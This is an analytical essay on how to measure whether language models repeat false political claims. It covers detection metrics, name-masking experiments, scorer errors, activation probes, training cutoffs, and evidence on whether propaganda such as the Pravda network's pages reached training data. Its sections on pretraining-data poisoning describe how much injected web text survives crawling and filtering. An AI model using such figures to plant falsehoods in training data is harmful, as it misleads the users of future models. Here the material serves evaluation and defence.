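Let H be the share of false claims that a model calls false, and F the share of true claims that it calls false. If declined and hedged answers are excluded, the repeat rate is 1 − H. This rate doesn't measure F, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned which claims are false from one that calls every claim false.

Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tested people's ability to detect faint signals, since some people say "yes" more readily than others. Their solution, signal detection theory, yields two numbers. *Discrimination*, written d′, measures how well the model tells false claims from true ones. *Response bias*, written c, measures how readily it says "false" whatever the claim:

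d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1.

The theory assumes that each claim produces some amount of evidence that it is false, and that the model says "false" when the amount passes a threshold. False claims form one bell curve along this scale and true claims another. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains with the same formulas, d′ is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model says "false" readily. (Laubrock treats true statements as the signal in the truth tests, which reverses the sign.)

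Three imaginary models show how the repeat rate can mislead.

| | H | F | Repeat rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5% | 0 | −1.64 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Model C | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20% | 2.49 | 0.40 |

Models A and B repeat false claims at the same rate, but A does not distinguish true claims from false ones at all. Model C repeats false claims four times as often as A but distinguishes them from true ones far better. A model like A could result from a post-training stage that rewards doubt, or from a lack of knowledge combined with a tendency to deny claims. A model that had learned the facts about these claims would resemble B or C.

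The formulas need a correction when a share is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Laubrock and Cacioli both use a common one, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A model that calls all 20 false claims false then gets an H of 20.5/21, or 0.976, instead of 1.

A more serious weakness is that d′ assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli measured how well three models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal spreads in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. When the spreads differ, a change in the model's readiness to say "false" can change the calculated d′ even if the model is no better or worse at telling true claims from false ones. Graded scores avoid this problem because the tester can use them to compute the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores as more false than a randomly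 chosen true one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on the model's threshold.

### What happens when the names disappear

In Lu and Setiawan's main experiment, a model looks more resistant to false claims while its judgement gets worse. They asked Qwen3-14B to label 2,554 AVeriTeC claims true or false using only its own knowledge, and took each verdict from the probabilities it gave the words "true" and "false". Then they used software to replace named details in each claim, such as people, places and dates, with neutral labels, and asked again. When a claim that Russia had developed a new COVID-19 vaccine became a claim that some country had developed a vaccine against something, the model's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

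| | Names shown | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| False claims called false (H) | 0.846 | 0.937 |
| True claims called true | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| True claims called false (F) | 0.579 | 0.869 |
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| d′ | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| c | −0.61 | −1.33 |

The paper does not report d′ or c, which are calculated here from the recall figures in its table. Masking halves d′, although accuracy barely changes. The model accepts fewer false claims (6.3 per cent, down from 15.4), which looks like an improvement on its own, but it also rejects 87 per cent of the true claims.

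The model rejected nearly all the false claims (H = 0.937) even when it could not tell whom or what they were about, so rejecting them did not require it to remember any fact-check. A high score on a test that uses only falsehoods may therefore not reflect what a model has learned about the claims. The same method could test resistance to the laboratories claim. If a model firmly denies that one unnamed country ran weapons laboratories in another, its denial of the original claim is weak evidence that it has learned anything about Ukraine.

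Lu and Setiawan wanted to know whether the model had recalled how the stories ended. A masked claim is harder to judge regardless of recall, so they repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, which had almost nothing to recall because its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5 per cent of the claims. Masking raised the share of true claims that GPT-2-XL called true from 39.4 to 68.6 per cent. It lowered that share for Qwen3-14B and for a second recent model, phi-4, which fell from 27.7 to 3.9 per cent.

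This makes recall the most likely explanation, though the control is weaker than it looks. GPT-2-XL is a much smaller and older model, and it could hardly tell the claims apart even with the names in place (the paper's figures imply a d′ of about 0.27), so removing the names could not make it much worse. Its shift towards "true" may reflect a different way of responding to odd-looking prompts, and subtracting one model's response from another's doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

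Lu and Setiawan anticipate part of this objection, arguing that a general drift towards "false" would lower confidence equally on true and false claims. Qwen3-14B's probability for "true" instead fell by 0.279 on true claims and only 0.089 on false ones. But the model had accepted few of the false claims to begin with, so its confidence in them could not fall as far. The proportional changes were more similar, with masking removing 69 per cent of the "true" verdicts on true claims and 59 per cent of those on false claims.

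The fall in d′ is open to a similar doubt. If the evidence varied about 1.8 times as much among false claims as among true ones, a shift in the threshold alone would produce both columns of the table. Cacioli found imbalances of about that size, though in a different task. Computing an AUC from the probabilities Lu and Setiawan already recorded, with and without the names, would show whether discrimination fell.

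### How many answers, and who scores them

A model may still repeat a false claim occasionally even if it never does so in a test. If it repeats the claim 5 per cent of the time, it has about a 5 per cent chance of giving 60 independent answers without a repeat. So 60 answers without a repeat are compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 answers, all without a repeat.

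Independent answers are hard to get. Repeated attempts at one question, as in the test by Alyukov and colleagues, add little independent evidence, and six paraphrases of each of ten claims still test only ten claims. Laubrock's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole groups of related texts, or pairs of statements, instead of single answers.

Measuring discrimination takes even more claims than measuring the repeat rate, because both H and F are uncertain. With 50 false claims and 50 true ones, an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.30 give a d′ of 1.81, with a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly ±0.6. A test of that size could rank two models only if their d′ values differed substantially.

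Most studies use software to score answers because there are thousands of them, too many to read by hand. The software's errors can be larger than the effects under study. Cacioli's scorer compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. A human check of 1,200 of its judgements found that it wrongly accepted 1.3 per cent of answers but missed 30.1 per cent of the correct ones, mostly because the list lacked a valid variant or the answer was wordy.

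If a scorer with those error rates had to detect repeats of a false claim, it would measure a rate of only 15 per cent for a model that repeats the claim in 20 per cent of answers. Cacioli argues that such misses affect all conditions alike and leave their order unchanged. That is reasonable for one model at several temperatures, but some models are wordier than others. Suppose a terser model also repeats the claim in 20 per cent of answers, and the scorer misses only 5 per cent of those repeats. The scorer would then measure the full 20 per cent, and the tester would report a difference between the models that doesn't exist.

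Language models can judge answers more flexibly than lists can. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort answers into correct, incorrect, partly correct and other, and a judge based on GPT-5 agreed with it 98.2 per cent of the time. This high agreement shows that the choice of judge matters little, but two judges that had learned the same falsehood would also agree on it. For disputed political claims, it is safer to give the judge a written account of what is true, so that it can compare the answer with that account instead of relying on its own weights.

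The sample of answers that people score by hand should include every model, language and question form in the test, with the models' names hidden. DeVerna and colleagues hand-checked the verdicts that software had extracted from 109 answers and found no errors. They checked only whether the software had copied each verdict correctly, which is much easier than deciding whether a long, hedged answer repeats the false claim.

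### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model processes a claim, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these numbers whether the claim is true. If the probe correctly classifies claims it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that distinguishes true claims from false ones, regardless of how the model then answers.

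On Laubrock's negated statements, probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model, but the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.80, out of a maximum of 4.54. The Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88, which means that its leaning towards "true" was on average stronger for the false statements. After the first stage of post-training, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that the models learned the geography during post-training.

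Probes add less on ordinary claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods of checking claims on nine datasets with three small open models. Their own method, INTRA, condenses each layer's activations into one list of numbers, uses a classifier to estimate from that list whether the claim is true, and combines the estimates from the middle third of the layers. Averaged over the three models, INTRA reached an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.720 for asking the models with worked examples and room to reason, and 0.775 for asking them with web search results supplied.

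Probes can also detect something other than truth. Laubrock trained one on plain statements and applied it to negated ones, and in both base models it sorted them the wrong way round. It had apparently learned whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". A probe applied to the laboratories claim could likewise respond to how often "Ukraine" and "biolabs" occur together in the training text, and so measure the rumour's popularity instead of its truth.

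Rewording the questions can also change the results. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a pattern in the activations separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original questions (AUC of at least 0.9997), but little better than guessing on paraphrases (AUC of 0.52 to 0.59). *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) similarly concludes that how well models internally separate true from false statements depends on how closely the statements resemble pretraining text.

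A probe therefore needs to be tested on topics and wordings it was not trained on, and compared with a classifier that has no access to the model. Laubrock made this comparison for the human-or-AI task. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes, so their success on that task did not depend on anything peculiar to the models. If word counts alone can separate a tester's true claims from the false ones, the pairs are badly matched.

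Probes need access to the weights, which the makers of most commercial chatbots don't give. Calderon and colleagues study part of the same question using only the model's answers. They count a fact as *stored* if the model can usually supply it when given the passage where it originally appeared, and as *known* if the model also correctly answers four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews other evidence that direct questions understate what a model has stored.

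A model that repeats the laboratories claim may therefore have stored the rebuttal and failed to recall it. Comparing the model's internal states with its answers can help narrow down the cause. If a well-tested probe separates the false claims from their true partners but the model denies both, the weights contain the information and something else, perhaps training in caution, determines the answer. If neither the probe nor the answers separate them, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the information, though a better probe might still find it.

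## How can one find out whether a false claim was in the training data?

To credit a model's training for its rejection of the laboratories claim, we first need to know what the training text contained about it. Most developers keep that text private. Outsiders can check whether the claim appears in a public web archive that developers use, but this is weak evidence about any particular model. A *completion test*, which gives a model the start of a known text and checks whether it reproduces the rest, can provide stronger evidence. A few models have published training text, which anyone can search.

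### Presence in a public crawl

DFRLab's April 2026 audit covered Common Crawl, whose monthly releases each hold roughly 2 billion pages. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Developers who train on recent crawls may therefore include the network's text in their training data, while this archive can have supplied very little of it to models trained before the increase. Even 40,000 pages would be 0.002 per cent of a single monthly release. DFRLab's researchers still write that the pages will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but the audit did not test this. The risk is probably greatest for obscure stories that appear nowhere else, since a handful of pages may be the only training data about them.

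Counts like these depend heavily on which sites a researcher includes. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains linked to the network. Brandizzi left out English for lack of computing power but still found almost 2 million documents for 2024. The search also found about 880,000 for 2020, although the network's English site has pages only from 2023 onwards.

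Two-thirds of Brandizzi's documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and well-known Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers have the word in their names, so much of the total may be ordinary journalism. Brandizzi acknowledges that the sites also carry legitimate news, and classed only about 2.68 per cent of the documents as hardcore propaganda. At that rate, the 2024 total would include about 53,000 such documents. Even these may not mention the laboratories claim, so someone has to check the pages' text to find out how often it appears.

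### What filters remove

Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a filtered web dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The listed domains accounted for 30 documents per million in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi suspects that the filters miss subtle propaganda, which is plausible because quality classifiers score text on style, not truth. However, genuine newspapers on the list would produce the same pattern.

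Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much text gets through each stage of a pipeline. They studied text that outsiders add to web pages, such as readers' comments, and estimated the share of crawled pages that could carry it into training data:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(page passes the filters)

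= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent.

Each probability applies only to pages that got through the stage before. The first comes from 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release, and 3.4 per cent of them had comments. For the second, the researchers replaced comments in stored copies of pages with test text. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the test text.

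The 5.5 per cent figure comes from the filters for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's training dataset. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses let 28.8 per cent of the pages through. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed the check for English, and 47.1 per cent of the English pages then passed the quality filter. Removing duplicates did not change the final figure.

The filters passed 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments, which Graf and colleagues do not consider a significant difference. The filters score whole pages, so a few sentences in a comment, true or false, have little effect on the score.

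The 0.13 per cent is a share of crawled pages, not of the finished training text. The filters discard most pages of every kind, so pages with comments probably make up a larger share of what remains. Graf and colleagues compare their figure with Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, but that is a share of the finished dataset, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. For any single claim, 0.13 per cent is also an upper limit, which would be reached only if every page with comments contained the claim. Other developers' crawlers and filters may give quite different results. For example, *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages in OLMo 2's training data are the top-scoring 10 per cent of a crawl that had already been filtered by rules and cleared of duplicates.

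The same reasoning applies to a false article on a website of its own. If 10,000 pages each had a 5.5 per cent chance of passing the filters, about 550 would remain. But pages from one site tend to pass or fail together, since blocking the site's address removes all of them and a classifier is likely to score similar pages alike. The filters can therefore remove every copy of a claim that appears on only one site, but will probably leave some copies if it has spread across many kinds of site.

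Filters can also target propaganda directly. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026), in *TildeOpen LLM*, describe a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde trained for 34 European languages. They blocked sites known for disinformation, including the Pravda network and Russian state media under EU sanctions. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted it into 200 topics by vocabulary and dropped the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

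They treated Russian differently because Russian law punishes public opposition to the war with up to 15 years in prison, which leaves the Russian-language web with a one-sided account. They know of no earlier language model trained with this kind of filtering.

They did not test whether it changed how the model handles false claims. They did no formal safety or bias evaluation, and write that the cost of training ruled out meaningful comparison runs. They also warn that the model may still sometimes produce Russian propaganda.

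The filter's effect is hard to predict because dropping whole topics removes Russian-language rebuttals along with the propaganda, and leaves in false claims in the other 33 languages. If the model rejected the laboratories claim in Russian, it may have done so because the propaganda was filtered out, or it may have been guessing because it had learned too little about the subject in Russian. Training a second model with the missing 5 per cent restored would show what the filter contributed.

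### Completion tests

DFRLab ran its completion tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. One test used RT's January 2023 article about the laboratories, which Common Crawl archived at least 17 times that year. Given the opening sentence, the model produced the rest almost word for word. A model is very unlikely to produce such a long and specific passage by chance, so the training text almost certainly included the article or a close copy.

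The researchers had no such success with Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages in 2023. They conclude that a model has not necessarily trained on a page just because the archive contains it. This is true, since filters can remove archived pages before training, but a failed completion is poor evidence that the text was missing from the training data.

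Models reproduce very little of what they train on. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three open base models on documents known to be in their training data. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from each dataset and sampled ten continuations for each document. Only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent of the continuations reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly, and most of those came from documents with duplicates in the data.

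Bergmanis and colleagues ran a similar check on TildeOpen, giving it the first halves of 965 documents from the last part of its training data. Only 51 continuations shared substantial wording with the real second half, and 36 of those were translations or computer code, which are easier to predict. One of the few ordinary texts among them was an Estonian medical document that appeared five times in the data, along with translations into other languages.

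Repetition may therefore explain DFRLab's contrasting results. The archive held at least 17 copies of one RT article. The 10,000 pages from the Doppelgänger site covered many articles, each of which may have appeared only once or twice. The model could have trained on all of them without being able to recite any.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages that were not in it. Comparing the two sets of results shows how strongly a completion suggests that a passage was in the training data. The table gives their results for 10-token endings, and their results for 50-token endings as Barmina and colleagues report them. The last two columns apply Bayes' rule, assuming that a passage had an even chance of being in the training data before the test.

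| Length of ending | Reproduced, if in training data | Reproduced, if not | Chance it was in the data after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 80% | 48.5% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% | 97% | 49.8% |

If a model reproduces 50 tokens of an article, that is strong evidence that the article was in its training data. A failure to reproduce them is almost no evidence that it was absent, and even a hundred failures on separate articles would only halve the odds that the claim was in the training data. Failures would count for more with a larger model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which probably memorises more, but finding out how much more would require testing it on documents known to be in its training data.

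A tester who has the weights can use a more sensitive method. Instead of waiting for the model to write the real ending, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. Cooper and colleagues compare this score with the scores of *controls*, which are similar texts that the model can't have seen. For an RT article from 2023, the controls could be RT articles on similar subjects from after the model's cutoff. With N controls, the test value is

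p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the article) / (N + 1).

A small value means that the model predicts the article much better than comparable new text. With 99 controls, the smallest possible value is 0.01, so a stricter test needs more controls.

This method can detect text that a completion test would never find. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books and found that a 50-token passage could count as memorised even when the model's probability of generating it was as low as 10⁻²⁷, far too low for it ever to appear in ordinary sampling. But a high p value doesn't prove that a text was absent from the training data, because the model may have trained on it without memorising the wording.

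Controls also reveal when the prompt, rather than the training data, accounts for a model's output. Cooper and colleagues tried an existing technique that searches for a prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. On Llama 2 13B, it worked for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for one that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

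A successful completion can also mislead because a model can complete a passage without having been trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected the 50-token passages that the models could complete. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained new models. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the passages, mostly because near-copies and shorter fragments remained or because the text followed an obvious pattern. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1 per cent.

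A completion is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular web page. This matters a lot in a copyright case but much less for a false claim, because a near-copy of the RT article would have exposed the model to the same claim. The test also can't show which account the model favours, since a base model may continue a fact-check just as easily.

Completion tests work best on base models. Because few developers release large ones, DFRLab used a model about two generations old. Its training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda network's pages existed, so the audit could not test whether any model had memorised them.

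### Searching the training text

An investigator can search an open model's training data for the claim. The main obstacle is the size of the data. To make Dolma 3 searchable, Barmina and colleagues built a 52-terabyte index, which took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. The index sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so a computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

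Public indexes save this effort if they cover the data the model was trained on. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used an index of an older dataset, Dolma 1.7, to find the text behind answers from OLMo 2 models. According to *OLMo-Detect*, OLMo 2 took material such as academic papers and Wikipedia from Dolma 1.7, but its web pages came from DCLM. Searching the older index for the laboratories claim could therefore miss most of the relevant web pages.

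Finding a false claim's wording in the training data doesn't show that the data supports the claim, because fact-checks repeat the claims they rebut. A search for "biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine" will return both RT and its critics. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) studied 12 disputed medical claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. They searched open training datasets for pairs of keywords and compared how often the documents supported and refuted each claim. A non-negligible share supported the claims, and models sometimes repeated them.

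An investigator can make such an estimate from a sample of the matches. In the same study, Jia and colleagues estimated how often medical abbreviations appeared with their medical meaning by having GPT-4o classify up to 500 matching documents for each abbreviation and scaling up the result. Suppose a search for the laboratories claim finds 20,000 documents, and that 150 of a random 500 assert the claim while 250 rebut it. The full set would then contain about 6,000 assertions and 10,000 rebuttals, each with a margin of error of roughly 800 or 900. The investigator also has to allow for pages that the developer repeated during training.

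An investigator can also start from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that finds the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, even though the training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool also searches post-training data, so it can find example answers that taught the model to deny or hedge accusations of this kind.

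Its developers caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. If a model writes that there is no evidence of American weapons laboratories in Ukraine, the tool may find the same sentence in a fact-check. The model could still have learned the answer from other documents, or put together a common phrase that happens to match. Many of the documents the tool finds are only loosely related to the answer. When GPT-4o graded the top-ranked document for each of 98 answers on a scale from 0 to 3, the average score was 1.82.

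Exact search misses claims that have been reworded or translated. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages of more than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. The result may not hold for news stories, but propaganda often spreads in reworded and translated versions.

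Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the slanted claims they tested survived such rewriting. A search for the original wording could then miss a claim that is still in the data. Barmina and colleagues mention a newer tool, SoftMatcha 2, that tolerates changed, added and missing words, which should help with light rewording. For heavier rewording, searching for the names and places that any version of the story would contain can help.

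### Comparing exposure with answers

Once researchers know whether a claim was in the training data, they can compare that with the model's answers. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *LUMOS* for true facts, using OLMo 2 assistants of three sizes. They counted a right answer as memorisation if the fact was in the training data (seen) and as generalisation if it was not (unseen). They counted a wrong answer as a failure to keep or recall the fact if it was seen, and as ignorance if it was unseen.

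For the seen facts, another language model wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in the training data. The unseen facts concerned events after 25 March 2025 and came from the news quiz RealTime QA and Wikipedia articles on current events. Each question had four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent right. The table shows the percentage of right answers when the models received no worked examples.

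| Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, from academic papers | 75.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 |
| Seen, from the web | 70.1 | 74.3 | 80.2 |
| Unseen, news quiz, filtered | 33.9 | 38.2 | 43.6 |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 32.9 | 36.4 | 43.8 |
| Unseen, news quiz, unfiltered | 24.6 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 47.5 | 52.6 | 60.5 |

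The filtered rows exclude every question that any of the three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts without seeing the options. Ye and colleagues wanted to remove questions that older knowledge could answer, but they acknowledge that this favours questions the models get wrong. For the largest model, the gap between seen web facts and unseen current events is 36 points with the filter and 20 without it. The models did worse on the news quiz without the filter, which is odd because the filter was meant to remove questions they could answer. The seen and unseen questions also came from different kinds of text and may differ in difficulty, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

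The unfiltered current events are the most useful comparison for false claims. The largest model chose the right answer to 60.5 per cent of questions about events that happened after its training, presumably by using older knowledge or ruling out unlikely options. A model could reject a false claim in the same way without having seen the claim or a correction. Answering correctly, even far more often than by guessing, is therefore not evidence that the model saw either one.

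The amount of exposure also matters. The largest model correctly answered 92.2 per cent of questions about the names that appeared most often in the training data, and 68.2 per cent of questions about names that appeared exactly once. These counts rely on exact matching, so some of the rare names may also have appeared in another form. Still, finding a single obscure rebuttal in the training data is much weaker evidence that the model's resistance comes from training than finding thousands.

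The training data may contain a false claim, its corrections, both or neither, so a false claim requires two counts, one of the claim and one of its corrections, rather than the single count that a true fact requires. The second count expands the LUMOS table from four cells to eight.

| In the training data | If the model rejects the claim | If the model repeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and corrections | It may have learned that the claim is false, though general caution could give the same answer | The corrections were too few or too weak, or the model failed to recall them |
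| Claim without corrections | Related facts or general caution probably led to the rejection | It probably learned the claim from the text |
| Corrections, with few or no pages asserting the claim | It probably learned from the corrections, but has faced little repetition of the claim | It may have kept the claim as the corrections quoted it and lost the verdict |
| Neither | It relied on older facts, caution or a guess | It guessed or went along with the question |

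Only the first row can show that a model has learned from corrections to resist a claim it saw many times in training. That row covers very different situations, from ten corrections among 10,000 assertions to the reverse, so the counts should be reported with the result. The paired true claim about American funding helps distinguish this learning from general caution.

Outsiders can't fill in this table for a closed commercial model. If a large model was trained on recent web text, its training data almost certainly included both the laboratories claim and its rebuttals. But outsiders don't know how many examples of each remained after filtering or how often the model trained on them. A developer could publish those counts for an agreed list of claims without releasing the training text.

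## How should models be grouped by training cutoff date?

A model can't have learned a claim in pretraining if nobody had made the claim before its training text ended. Suppose a rumour first appears in June 2025. It won't be in the training text of a model whose text ends in 2024, but it probably will be in that of a successor whose text runs to 2026. If the two models answer differently with search off, that exposure may be the reason. The tester can make this comparison without seeing or changing any training data. Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL as a control based on the same reasoning.

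The comparison requires three dates: when the claim first appeared, when corrections became common, and when each model's knowledge ends. The third is the hardest to establish.

### Three periods in the life of a falsehood

A false claim may circulate for a while before fact-checks and denials appear. What a model could have learned about the claim therefore depends on whether its training text ends before the claim existed, while it was circulating uncorrected, or after corrections were published.

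| Training text ends | What the model could have learned | Prediction if exposure shapes the answers | Prediction if the model is only cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the claim exists | Older facts on the subject | A baseline repeat rate, set by those facts and by guessing | Low repeat rate, with true partner claims rejected too |
| While the claim circulates uncorrected | The claim | Repeat rate above the baseline | No change |
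| After corrections become common | The claim and its corrections | Repeat rate falls again, while the model still accepts true partner claims | No change |

Training text accumulates, so a model whose cutoff falls after the corrections to a false claim has usually also been trained on the text from before them. If the claim circulated for two years before a handful of corrections appeared, the later model may repeat it almost as often as models with earlier cutoffs.

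Many claims don't divide neatly into these periods. Similar stories were circulating before the laboratories claim appeared, so it has no clean period before it existed, and the American denial came at once, so it has almost no period without correction. An obscure story in a data void, by contrast, may go uncorrected for years. The best claims for this test have a datable origin and a gap of many months before the first prominent correction, because testers can rarely date a model's knowledge to the nearest month.

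### Stated and effective cutoffs

The *stated cutoff* is the date a developer gives for the end of the training data. The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which the model shows knowledge. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff and found that it can be years earlier than the stated one.

They measured it separately for each source of text, using *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

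perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

"Dated Data" tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, to find which month's versions each model predicted best. For models trained on the Pile dataset, that month was March 2020, the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019.

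Cheng and colleagues then searched the RedPajama data and found that more than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. New releases of Common Crawl contain many old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. The same could happen with news reports of a false claim. If a newspaper reports an accusation and later adds that it was false, copies of the first version may outnumber copies of the corrected one, even in training data collected after the correction.

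The perplexity method needs the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which the makers of many commercial models don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses questions instead. The team gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and selected 1,713 by hand, or about seven for every week. Each question is about something that was hard to predict before the news broke, such as the date of an actor's death.

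The language model that had drafted the questions also scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the correct ones. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions. With the scores in date order, an algorithm called PELT looked for *changepoints*, the dates at which the average score shifts. It chooses the division of the timeline that minimises

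(total misfit within the segments) + (penalty × number of changepoints).

The misfit measures how far scores deviate from the pattern of their segment. The penalty stops the algorithm from adding a changepoint whenever several scores in a row are low by chance.

xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 out of 2 on questions about events from the start of 2021 until late 2024. The algorithm placed changepoints at 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, and the share of questions that Grok-4 declined rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent. This fits xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. But when asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 answered November 2023 (October 2023 in the paper's summary table), which is at least a year too early. A tester who believed that answer would treat a year's worth of claims as new to the model when many of them were probably in its training data.

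OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B shows a larger discrepancy. Pęzik and colleagues list its stated cutoff as July 2024, but its scores dropped in September 2023, and its own answer was September 2021. OpenAI stated the same September 2021 cutoff for the much older GPT-3.5, so GPT-OSS may have learned the date from text about earlier chatbots.

Some developers don't state a training cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues found no stated date for 12 of their 35 models, including those from DeepSeek and Amazon. For an open model, the cutoff can be no later than the release of the weights. A company can change a model behind an API after release, so the tester should record the exact version and measure its cutoff at the time of the test.

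### What a measured cutoff can get wrong

Several models in LLMLagBench have two changepoints. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained such models in phases, with a main body of text ending in early 2023 and a smaller amount of later text.

That explanation is doubtful for the drop in February 2023. At least 11 models from nine companies have their first changepoint on the 19th or 26th of that month, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a source of text that many developers use may have shrunk. Grok-4 shows no drop, so the change can't have affected every model equally. Comparing each model's scores with those of models known to have much later training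 text would help distinguish a real cutoff from a change in the questions.

The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on American inflation figures, share prices, interest-rate decisions and similar facts, with options arranged so that guessing would be right about 27 per cent of the time. It excluded numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023, fell to the level of guessing on facts from after the second quarter of 2021. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the same model's last drop came in September 2023.

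Financial figures are hard for models to remember, and an election winner's name appears in news stories far more often than a monthly exchange rate. A study of political falsehoods should therefore estimate each model's cutoff using questions about political events, ideally in the same language and from the same countries as the claims.

A third way to estimate a cutoff uses verb tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave base models openings such as "In 2019 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs with those of present and future ones. The estimate is the first year for which the past tense is less probable. Across 13 base models, the estimate differed from the end of the pretraining data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

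That comparison is somewhat unfair to Cheng and colleagues, whose method dates the versions of Wikipedia that a model best predicts, not the end of its training data. Their main finding was a gap between the two. The grammar test is quick, but an error of ten months can place a model in the wrong period of a claim's history. The test also reflects how writers use tenses around a given year, which may be weak evidence of whether the model has learned that year's events.

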